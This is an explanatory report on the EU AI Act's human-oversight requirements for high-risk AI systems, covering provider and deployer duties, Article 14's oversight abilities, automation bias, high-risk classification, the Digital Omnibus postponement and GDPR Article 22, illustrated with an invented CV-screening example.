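# Human oversight under the EU AI Act: roles, training, authority and how well human review works

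## The Act's oversight roles and the terms needed to follow them

The European Union adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. The Act's most detailed requirements concern high-risk AI systems, the classes of system it lists as posing a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. One of those requirements is human oversight, which means that people must be able to watch a high-risk system while it is in use, notice when it goes wrong and step in. This requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The organisation that uses the system will then have to assign the work to particular people, the overseers, and not to a company or department.

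Under the Act, overseers need to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and have the means to disregard or reverse that output or stop the system. Whether people can do this in practice is an empirical question, and there are reasons for doubt. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) states in its briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that adding a person to a decision process does not by itself produce better outcomes. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research centre, told Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying once a human is looking.

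The European Commission (2025) described an experiment in which HR and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. A "fair" AI reduced gender bias in the decisions, but the professionals were still influenced by their existing biases and often put company interests ahead of fairness. The finding concerns discrimination and doesn't show how many bad recommendations reviewers catch, but it suggests that reviewers are a source of error as well as a check on the AI.

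### Provider and deployer

*Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) describes two ways a system can be classed as high-risk under the Act. The first covers products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside assessment under EU product law, such as certain medical devices. The second covers systems intended for use in a listed area, such as biometric identification, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. For both groups, the Act divides oversight duties between the provider and the deployer, which are defined in *Article 3* of the European Commission's online edition. The provider is the body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal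 purposes. The provider must build oversight controls into the system and identify the measures the deployer should take. *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

An organisation can be both provider and deployer. An employer that buys a screening tool from a software company is a deployer, while one that builds its own tool and puts it into service under its own name is also the provider. Griesel and Matschak point out that when the two are separate, the deployer is less able to oversee the system if the provider picks the wrong oversight measures or builds them badly. For example, a recruiter cannot question a candidate's score if the tool shows only the word "reject".

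An invented example makes the roles easier to compare. An employer uses a CV-screening system, assumed to be high-risk, on 10,000 job applications a month. The system recommends rejecting 8,000 of them. Of these recommendations, 400 are wrong, meaning that a careful panel reading the same applications would reverse them, and the other 7,600 are right. Nobody at the employer knows in advance which 400 are wrong. An overseer overrides the system by disregarding or reversing one of its outputs. Good oversight would consist largely of overriding the 400 wrong recommendations and leaving the other 7,600 alone.

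### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Discussions of oversight usually describe the human role with three terms that entered EU policy in 2019: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission had set up to draft ethical guidance, presented its guidelines on 8 April of that year. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page lists seven requirements for trustworthy systems. The first is human agency and oversight, which an organisation can achieve through any of the three approaches. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper from the same day, repeats the group's definitions in a footnote.

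The Commission defines human-in-the-loop in a footnote as human intervention in every decision cycle of the system, which it calls "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. Griesel and Matschak report the expert group's definition as the *capability* to intervene in every cycle, a word the footnote omits. Under the expert group's definition, a recruiter is in the loop if she could stop any given rejection, even if she stops none and opens very few. In common use the term is stricter and means that a person approves each decision.

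In the strict version of the CV example, a recruiter opens an application, sees the system's recommendation, and clicks to accept or override it, 10,000 times a month. Over 20 working days, that is 500 applications a day. If she did nothing else for eight hours, she would have just under a minute for each. On an average day she would see 400 recommendations to reject, of which 20 would be wrong, with nothing to show which ones. If she clicks "accept" without reading, her review is nominal, meaning that she formally approves the outputs but does not examine them. Review is also nominal when the person has no power to change the result.

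The expert group defines human-on-the-loop as human intervention during the system's design and monitoring of its operation. Most people now use the term to mean only that a person monitors the running system and can intervene. The employer's on-the-loop overseer would use a dashboard to compare this week's rejection rate with last week's and look for a sudden drop in one group of applicants. She would also follow up complaints and pause the system if something looked wrong, but rejections would go out without her approval. If she also read 50 randomly chosen rejected applications a day, she would read 1,000 of the 8,000 in a month and could expect to come across about 50 of the 400 wrong rejections. The other 350 applicants would be rejected without a human reading their applications. The dashboard would not help them much, because a system that makes the same 400 mistakes every month has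 steady statistics.

Human-in-command is broader. It is the ability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use the system. In the example, this role belongs to the head of recruitment, whose decisions affect all 10,000 applicants although she may not read a single CV. She decides whether the system should screen applicants for apprenticeships at all, since school-leavers have little on their CVs to score. She also sets how much discretion recruiters have, makes sure they can override a recommendation, and withdraws the system if the monthly figures or complaints warrant it.

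An employer could well have all three at once. The European Commission presented them in 2019 as examples of governance mechanisms. Its rule of thumb was that, other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance a system needs. So an employer that moves its recruiters from reviewing each decision to monitoring a dashboard should expect to test the system more thoroughly before launch. Griesel and Matschak regard the scheme as only a first approach, too coarse for the variety of systems the Act covers. They expect organisations to prefer the finer scale of automation levels in a draft international standard.

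### What Article 14 requires instead

None of the three terms appears in the Act's article on human oversight. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. Describing a process as human-in-the-loop therefore gives an employer no legal advantage. Outside a special rule for remote biometric identification, the article does not require a person to approve each output before it takes effect.

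In the CV example, the risk is that a qualified person loses a chance of work, perhaps because of a legally protected characteristic. A system that scores CVs and emails rejections itself is more autonomous than one that puts a suggestion in a recruiter's queue, so it calls for stronger measures. Context includes the volume of applications, the kind of job and whether the applicant has any way to object. The weight of each criterion is unsettled. Griesel and Matschak note that the legislators did not explain "appropriate", "proportionate" and "context", but they argue that the standard should generally be demanding because every system within the article's scope is already high-risk.

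"Effectively" has the same problem. None of the 68 definitions in the Act's original Article 3 covers human oversight or effective human oversight. The EDPS, which states that it is not interpreting the law, defines oversight as effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, by preventing harm, promoting fairness or improving the quality of decisions. This is a useful working test because it is based on results. By that measure, an employer has very little effective oversight if a recruiter approves every rejection and nearly all of the 400 errors still go through.

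### From guidelines to law

EU law provided for a form of human review before the AI Act. As the European Commission recalled in its 2019 paper, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain solely automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome. The affected person has to invoke that right, so a rejected applicant must first learn that the decision was automated and then ask for human intervention. The expert group's guidelines instead treated human oversight as a property that the system and its governance should have from the outset, but the guidelines were non-binding.

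A year later, in its *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the European Commission argued for a regulatory framework on top of the voluntary guidance. It said feedback on the guidelines had shown that existing law in many economic sectors did not specifically cover human oversight. According to Griesel and Matschak, the White Paper also listed forms that oversight might take. A person could validate an output before it took effect, or review it afterwards with the power to revise it. A person could monitor the system and intervene in real time. The designers could also build in limits at which the system would hand the decision to a human.

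The Commission's formal proposal of April 2021 put human oversight into Article 14 and described what oversight measures had to achieve, without prescribing any of those forms. Much of the later negotiation was over how much to expect of overseers. The proposal called for them to fully understand the system's capacities and limitations. The European Parliament's amendments of June 2023 called for a sufficient understanding, on the view that nobody fully understands a complex, partly autonomous system. The text agreed in 2024 requires that overseers can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Parliament also introduced the idea that oversight should be proportionate to risk, which survives as the "commensurate" test. It replaced the proposal's word "user" with "deployer" to distinguish, for example, an employer running a screening system from a private person on the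 internet.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the date when the high-risk duties start to apply. The European Commission's consolidated text shows no change to Article 14.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output, is the one human weakness that Article 14 names. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of this bias, especially where the system gives recommendations for people to act on, as in CV screening. Parliament had wanted providers to make sure that overseers were specifically told about the bias. Griesel and Matschak report that the negotiators dropped this requirement from the provider's obligations and left a more general duty concerning AI literacy, the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way.

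Several things contribute to this tendency. A recommendation frames the choice before the reviewer has formed a view. Reviewers may assume the system has expertise they lack, particularly when it works on specialised data. They may also fear the consequences of wrongly overriding the system. The EDPS treats this fear as a lack of real authority, even where the rules grant that authority on paper. Its briefing cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

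The same briefing describes the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision and frequently followed the tool. This is weaker evidence than the mammogram experiment, in which the researchers could compare the readings with the correct answer, because officers would also agree frequently with a tool that was usually right. Still, the Durham case shows how a tool that formally only advises can come close to determining the decision. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this situation.

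Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following wrong advice. For example, the system recommends rejecting an applicant who has eight years of relevant experience under an unfamiliar job title, and the recruiter accepts the recommendation even though she has the CV open in front of her. Each of the 400 wrong rejections is an opportunity for this error. An error of omission is missing a problem that the system did not flag. For example, a software update might leave the system unable to read two-column CVs, so that it gives them low scores without any warning. The overseer at the dashboard sees no alert and concludes that nothing is wrong.

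The distinction affects what an employer should do. Asking recruiters to form their own view of a CV before they see the recommendation may reduce errors of commission. It doesn't help the overseer at the dashboard, who sees no recommendation and has to look for problems herself, for instance by opening applications that the system processed without raising an alert. Telling everyone to be more suspicious is worse than either measure, because people can also distrust a system that is right, and in the example there are 19 correct rejections for every wrong one.

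## Working out which oversight duties apply and from when

To work out what human oversight the AI Act requires, an employer with a CV-screening system must establish whether the system is high-risk, whether the employer is its provider or its deployer, and when the duties start. The employer must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 already restricts decisions made without real human involvement, so the employer can't leave that part of the work until 2027.

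### Is the system high-risk?

Article 6 of the AI Act refers to Annex I, which lists EU product laws, and Annex III, which lists particular uses of AI in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, explains the article most fully. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

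Annex I covers products and safety components that need an outside assessment. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the definition of "safety component". AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. On a hospital scanner, software that helps a technician find a menu would normally fall outside the definition, but software whose failure could give the patient too much radiation would count.

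A system falls under Annex III only if its intended purpose matches a use on the list. Operating in one of the eight areas isn't enough. The employment entry covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The CV-screening system filters applications and evaluates candidates.

The provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This matters for general-purpose tools such as chatbots, which can rank CVs although nobody built them for it. If a provider presents its tool as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Banning use for recruitment in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising shows a recruiter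 using the tool to pick candidates.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A provider can exempt an Annex III system that fits one of four descriptions. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files. It may improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text. It may compare finished human decisions with earlier patterns, provided it does not replace or influence them without proper human review. Or it may do preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing documents. Systems of all four kinds are assumed not to materially influence the decision. The European Commission reads the conditions narrowly and regards the list as complete, so a provider cannot argue more generally that its system is harmless.

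The CV-screening system does not qualify for the exemption, for two separate reasons. First, it recommends rejecting 8,000 particular people a month. In the Commission's view, a system that produces a specific recommendation on a case is not doing preparatory work, because its output plays a decisive role. Second, the exemption does not cover any system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely performance at work. Predicting which applicants would do the job well is profiling, although grouping them by age need not be.

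According to the Commission, having a human reviewer does not change this result, because a system's class depends on its purpose and human involvement does not alter that purpose. The type and degree of human involvement can help a provider show that a task is procedural or preparatory, or that a person had already finished the work. Adding a requirement for human review to a system that scores candidates does not help show any of these things.

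A human reviewer's presence does not remove a system's high-risk status, because human oversight is one of the duties that follow from that status. If it did, an employer could appoint someone to approve every output and escape the requirement that overseers be competent and able to intervene. Showing that recruiters often override the system would not be enough either. A high override rate is not one of the four conditions, and the provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market, when no recruiter has yet overridden it.

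The quality of human review matters for the exemption covering tools that compare finished decisions with past patterns. If recruiters reject applicants without AI and a tool then flags rejections that seem inconsistent with earlier ones, the Commission would expect the second human review to be meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer should consider what the first recruiter considered as well as the flag, and the tool should explain the discrepancy without proposing a new outcome.

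The draft contains many examples from recruitment, which are useful because the same department may use tools on both sides of the line.

| Tool | Status in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks candidates for recruiters, who can override it | High-risk | The ranking is a primary input to the decision |
| Gives applicants a background-check risk score | High-risk | It profiles applicants and influences who advances |
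| Organises CV information in a searchable database | Exempt | It has no material effect on selection |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Exempt | It returns only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" |
| Looks for bias in anonymised records of past hiring | Exempt | People have already completed the assessments |
| Flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements | Outside Annex III | It does not recruit or select anyone |

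A provider could try to split one high-risk tool into several exempt ones, for example by selling a CV reader, a skills matcher and a shortlist builder as separate modules. The Commission would assess the modules together if their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work through linked actions.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. If the exemption is valid, the provider's duties under Article 14 and the deployer's duties under Article 26 do not apply. An employer whose supplier claims the exemption therefore has good reason to look up the database entry and ask for the supplier's reasoning. National market surveillance authorities can re-examine the classification, order corrections,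 and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

### The state of the guidelines

The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for the classification guidelines, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a news report from an association of privacy professionals. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July. The Commission aims to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance company.

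As of October 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have published a final version of the draft, or the further guidelines it promised on the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of providers and deployers. Those further guidelines would matter more for human oversight, because the draft covers only whether a system is high-risk, not how to satisfy Article 14. An employer classifying a system can use the draft as the best available indication of what authorities will think, but should record its own reasoning and check it against the final text.

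### Provider or deployer?

The employer in the example bought its screening system, so it is the deployer. Under Article 25, it would also take on the provider's obligations if it put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modified such a system, or changed the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it became high-risk.

An employer can easily change an AI system's purpose by accident. Suppose the employer pays for a general-purpose chatbot whose supplier has clearly and consistently excluded its use in recruitment. A recruiter pastes in 200 CVs and asks for a ranking, the results look sensible, and the department adopts the method. The employer has changed the chatbot's purpose and would have a provider's duties, including the duty to build in the oversight measures that Article 14 requires.

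As amended by the Omnibus, Article 25 requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one, for instance by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing. This does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An employer that became the new provider would then be responsible for the system's oversight controls but would have no right under the article to learn how the system tends to fail.

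Outsourcing can make it unclear whether the employer is a deployer. The Commission's final guidelines on the transparency duties in Article 50, a different part of the Act, offer some help. According to *Label Me This* (2026), an article by the law firm Jones Walker, a deployer under those guidelines takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control. A company that hires an advertising agency and leaves it to decide whether to use AI is not a deployer. By analogy, an employer that hires a recruitment agency is probably not the deployer of the agency's screening system if it never discusses the agency's tools, but probably is if it chooses the system and sets the scoring criteria.

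### Which date applies?

The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain Articles 6, 14 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems (originally 2 August 2026) and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems (originally 2 August 2027). The employer using the CV-screening system therefore has no duty under Article 26 to appoint overseers until 2 December 2027. The amended Article 4 already imposes a looser duty to support staff's AI literacy.

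Article 111 treats systems already in use differently. The Act applies to operators, including providers and deployers, of these older high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly after a cut-off date. The Commission's May draft still gave that date as 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council explain in the Omnibus that the grace period is for systems already on the market before the relevant provisions apply, which points to 2 December 2027 for the CV-screening system. An employer that intends to rely on the grace period should confirm the date in the amended article.

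The grace period covers a type and model of system, not just the individual copies sold before the cut-off. If a supplier lawfully sold the first copy of its screening system in 2026, it could still sell the same design in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. An employer that bought it in 2029 would apparently have no duty to appoint overseers either.

How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. The Act's original recitals equate it with a "substantial modification", broadly a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An older system never had such an assessment, so there is no clear baseline. Redesigning a button would surely not count, and replacing the scoring model with a different kind of model probably would. Screening software often changes in ways that are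 harder to classify, such as monthly retraining on new hiring data.

The transition rules are stricter for public authorities. If the employer were a city council using a system intended for public authorities, both it and the provider would have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design had not changed, according to the European Commission.

### Exceptions for regulated products

For Annex I systems, the new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, where EU product law already provides equal or better protection. The limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that identify which systems and requirements are affected. Until it does, the maker of an AI-based medical device cannot be sure whether it will follow Article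 14 or an equivalent rule in medical device law.

Article 2(13) also covers Articles 17 to 25, but not Article 26. A hospital using the device would still have to assign oversight to competent people, even if the manufacturer's design duties came from another law. The provision does not affect the CV-screening system, which is high-risk under Annex III.

The Omnibus moved machinery to the part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, to the annex of the Machinery Regulation, and those rules should apply by 2 August 2028.

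### Why the legislators delayed the duties

The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance were not ready, and member states were behind in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies. They thought keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs too far. IAPP reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause.

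European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management by providers, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest. The missing standards explain the delay better for providers than for deployers. A provider has some reason to wait for a standard before it redesigns its software, but a deployer doesn't need one to give recruiters time to read CVs and authority to override the system.

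In November 2025 more than 100 civil society organisations and trade unions, including the network European Digital Rights, called on the Commission to halt its digital omnibus proposals, which they regarded as a rollback of fundamental rights. Critics also objected to a proposal to drop registration for systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3), because the public would then have no way to find out about them. The legislators kept registration but reduced the information that providers must submit.

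The postponement disadvantages the people whom the systems assess. It lasts 16 months for Annex III systems, and in that time the system in the example would wrongly recommend rejecting 6,400 applicants. Nobody can say how many of those errors Article 14 would have prevented, but those applicants will have to rely on other law.

### What already applies: Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example, so a rejection by the CV-screening system would very likely count as such a decision.

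The article allows an organisation to make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The right to human intervention on request applies when the organisation relies on the contract or consent.

Much therefore depends on the word "solely". Under joint guidelines issued by the EU's data protection authorities in 2018, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result does not count. If any human involvement were enough, an employer could avoid Article 22 by having an assistant approve every output without reviewing it.

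The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. The court found, on the evidence before it, that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. It rejected Uber's argument that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, which a lower court had accepted in 2021. In a related ruling the same day, it ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain automated decisions about its drivers that drew on fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles. Under the Uber ruling, a company that relies on human review has to be able to show what its reviewers did.

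In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on a different situation in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt, and a bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, both companies might escape responsibility under Article 22, because the agency would not be deciding and the bank might not know how the score was calculated.

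It is not clear how far the judgment applies to the CV-screening system. SCHUFA produced its scores for its own business, while a software supplier often processes applications on behalf of the employer, who then remains responsible for the decision. The judgment also doesn't specify how strongly someone must draw on a score. In the example, 7,600 of the 8,000 recommendations to reject are right, so a perfect reviewer would agree with 95% of them. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't prove by itself that the review was symbolic. The employer would need other evidence, such as whether recruiters opened the CVs and how long they spent on them.

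Whether a decision is solely automated under Article 22 depends on how the employer organises the work. If a recruiter reads each CV, can reject the recommendation and sometimes does, the decision is probably not solely automated. If she clicks "accept" without reading, it is, regardless of the employer's written procedures. Rejections that go out automatically while she watches a dashboard are also solely automated. If she reads a random 1,000 of them afterwards, the other 7,000 are still solely automated.

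An employer that rejects applicants automatically would need one of the exceptions. The authorities' 2018 guidelines accept that a business with tens of thousands of applications for a popular job may need to sift out irrelevant ones automatically. It is doubtful that 10,000 a month across many jobs would be enough, particularly if the employer could afford more recruiters.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed making this easier through a separate bill on data law. The bill would reword Article 22 of the GDPR so that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This appears to still be a proposal. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not amend the GDPR, and in it the European Parliament and Council restated that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from special rules on using personal data to correct bias and to test systems.

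### How the two laws differ

An employer can satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR and fail Article 14 of the AI Act, or the reverse. Article 22 concerns whether a person really made a particular decision, while Article 14 concerns whether a system's design lets people oversee it effectively.

If the recruiters read every CV with care and decide for themselves, Article 22 probably doesn't apply to their decisions. The system is still high-risk because its purpose is to evaluate candidates, so from December 2027 it must have the oversight features that Article 14 requires. If the system instead rejects people automatically while a well-trained overseer monitors it, with good tools and the power to stop it, that arrangement might satisfy Article 14, which doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. But it would breach Article 22 today unless an exception applied.

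The difference is greatest for older systems. An employer that keeps using an unchanged screening system from 2026 may never have to meet the AI Act's oversight requirements, but any applicant it rejects without real human involvement can still invoke Article 22 of the GDPR.

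## Building a system that people can oversee

Most of the work under Article 14 falls to the provider, which in the CV example is the company that sells the screening system. From 2 December 2027, it will have to choose the oversight measures and make sure the employer's overseers have five particular abilities.

Designing a system that people can oversee starts with identifying its risks. Under Article 14(2), in the European Commission's consolidated text, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This applies both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, a provider can easily foresee that a recruiter might click "accept" 400 times in a morning, or that an employer might buy a tool for screening warehouse workers and use it to screen nurses.

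Article 14(2) emphasises risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight therefore supplements good engineering. If a system can't read two-column CVs, the provider should fix this before asking recruiters to watch for them.

### Measures in the software and measures for the deployer

Article 14(3) lets the provider build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures appropriate for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider must identify these measures before the system goes on the market, so the deployer shouldn't have to invent its own oversight after buying the software.

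Suppose the supplier wants recruiters to look at a CV before they accept a rejection. It could keep the "accept" button inactive for 30 seconds. The delay would apply to every recruiter, and the employer couldn't drop it in a busy week. But with 400 recommended rejections a day, the delays would add up to 3 hours and 20 minutes, and recruiters could still wait them out without reading the CVs.

Alternatively, the supplier could specify that the employer should have someone read 50 randomly chosen rejected applications a day. The employer could give the task to its best recruiter and increase the number for jobs where mistakes matter most. But at ten minutes each, 50 applications take more than eight hours. The employer might give up after two weeks, and the supplier might never find out.

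Providers have a commercial reason to prefer measures that the customer carries out, because the customer pays for them. The requirement that such measures be "appropriate" for the deployer limits this somewhat. If the manual told recruiters to read all 8,000 rejected applications in full, at ten minutes each, the employer would need more than eight full-time people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. An unrealistic instruction in a manual has this effect because it exposes the employer to blame without helping the applicants.

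### Leftover risk and the instructions for use

Article 9, on risk management, affects how much a provider can leave to oversight. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and add controls for those it can't eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Any remaining risk must be acceptable.

Suppose the supplier's engineers have improved its scoring model as far as they can, and it still wrongly recommends rejecting 400 applicants a month. If trials suggest that recruiters would catch 100 of these errors, the remaining risk is 300 wrongly rejected people a month. If the supplier writes "human review" in its risk file and treats the problem as solved, it is assuming that recruiters will catch all 400.

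Training from the supplier makes most sense when the supplier knows something the employer doesn't. The supplier has seen the system fail in tests and with other customers, so it could give recruiters a set of CVs that the system misread and explain each mistake. It knows much less about what the employer wants from a warehouse manager, for example.

Article 13(3) also requires the supplier to describe the oversight measures, including the technical features that help people interpret the output, in the instructions for use. These are the information a provider must give deployers about a system, including its purpose and limits. An instruction that "a qualified person should review all results" would give the employer almost no help. A more useful one would state how many recommendations a recruiter could review in an hour during the supplier's tests, how many errors she missed at that speed,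 and which kinds of CV need a closer look. The employer could then work out before signing the contract whether it has enough recruiters.

### The abilities that overseers need

Article 14(4)(a) covers the overseer's ability to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance. The supplier could provide a page showing average scores by job, language and CV layout, next to a list of the CVs the system is known to read badly. If a software update made two-column CVs unreadable, the average for that layout would fall sharply even if the overall rejection rate hardly moved. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly.

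More information can make it harder to notice what matters. If the page has 30 indicators and each raises a false alert on one working day in 20, the overseer will deal with one or two false alerts on an average day and may start to dismiss them. The monitoring has failed if rejected applicants or hiring managers keep discovering faults before she does.

To help recruiters stay aware of automation bias, as Article 14(4)(b) requires, the supplier could hide the recommendation until the recruiter has read the CV and entered a provisional decision. But this removes much of the time saving the employer bought the system for, and a recruiter with under a minute per application may enter "reject" every time just to reach the next screen. Recruiters may still be relying too heavily on the system if those who disagree with it at first nearly always switch to its recommendation, even in cases where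 a panel later prefers their original view.

Article 14(4)(c) covers the interpretation of a system's output, and people can misread even a simple score of 62. One recruiter may take it for a 62% chance that the applicant would do the job well. Another may think the applicant did better than 62% of the others. The supplier may have meant only that the CV was a fairly close match to the job advertisement. The supplier could replace the number with a statement such as "no forklift licence found" and link it to the relevant part of the CV, so that a recruiter can check it in seconds.

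However, the missing licence may not be the real reason for the low score, and a neat explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Gaube and colleagues note that explanations don't guarantee understanding or reliable intervention. An employer can easily test the display by asking several recruiters what the same output means. If their answers differ, the display isn't presenting the output clearly enough.

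Article 14(4)(d) concerns the power to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. In the ordinary sense of these words, a recruiter disregards a recommendation if she decides without it, overrides it if she changes "reject" to "interview", and reverses it if she reopens an application after the rejection has gone out.

Overriding should take about as much effort as accepting. If accepting takes one click and overriding means filling in a form, recruiters have an incentive to accept. But written reasons can help the employer find recruiters who override out of prejudice. The supplier could keep that benefit by asking for a short reason in a random sample of all decisions, including acceptances.

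Overrides can also fail for technical reasons that recruiters would not see. For example, a recruiter clicks "override", but the email program reads the original recommendation and sends the rejection anyway. The employer should therefore compare the number of overridden rejections with the number of those applicants who moved forward.

### Why a stop control needs a safe state

Article 14(4)(e) requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. The system must then stop "in a safe state", which the provider has to define.

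Suppose the overseer presses the stop button after the system has scored 250 of the day's 500 applications and recommended rejecting 200 people. If the software treats unscored applications as unsuccessful, she has rejected the other 250. If the email program keeps sending queued messages, the 200 may get their rejections while she believes everything has stopped. A safer stop function would hold unsent emails, mark unscored applications as waiting, and keep a record of what the system had already done. The supplier is better placed than a recruiter to design this because it knows how the programs connect.

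In other settings, stopping the system is dangerous. Gaube and colleagues apply their framework to automated insulin delivery, among other cases. A pump that switched off could leave a patient without insulin, so its safe state would more likely be a preset dose or manual control.

A safe halt also needs a fallback process, because applications keep arriving. At ten minutes each, reading 500 a day would take more than ten full-time recruiters. Without a plan, the employer would have 2,500 unread applications after a week, and managers would press for a restart whether or not anyone had found the fault. The employer could extend closing dates and have recruiters start with the most urgent vacancies. The employer has to provide the staff for such a plan, though the supplier can specify that one must exist.

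Another design decision is who can stop the system. If any recruiter can stop everything, some will do so over trivial problems and delay hundreds of applicants, but a stop that needs three signatures may come too late. Rejection emails can usually wait a day, so the supplier could let any overseer pause them and reserve the full stop for a senior overseer. The stop control has failed if overseers know about a serious fault but leave the system running because nobody could handle the backlog.

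### How much "effectively" and "proportionate" demand

Article 14 doesn't say how many errors overseers must catch for oversight to count as effective. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which fits the aim in Article 14(2). They describe three increasingly demanding forms:

- In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, as when a recruiter receives the CVs that the software can't read.
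- Error detection means finding the bad outputs among those that look normal, such as the 20 wrong rejections in a day's 400.
- Synergy means that the person corrects wrong outputs and trusts right ones so well that the two together outperform either alone.

Handover alone is probably not enough for the CV-screening system, because the 400 wrong recommendations look exactly like the 7,600 right ones, so nothing would trigger a handover. Synergy is probably more than the article requires, since its stated aim is to reduce risk. Error detection is therefore the most plausible standard, but an employer can't ignore the harm from recruiters overriding good recommendations, which may create new risks for other applicants.

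The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify the five abilities and let the provider adapt the form of a control. Someone overseeing a fast-moving robot needs a stop button that works at once, while a recruiter can wait a minute for the software to finish saving its records.

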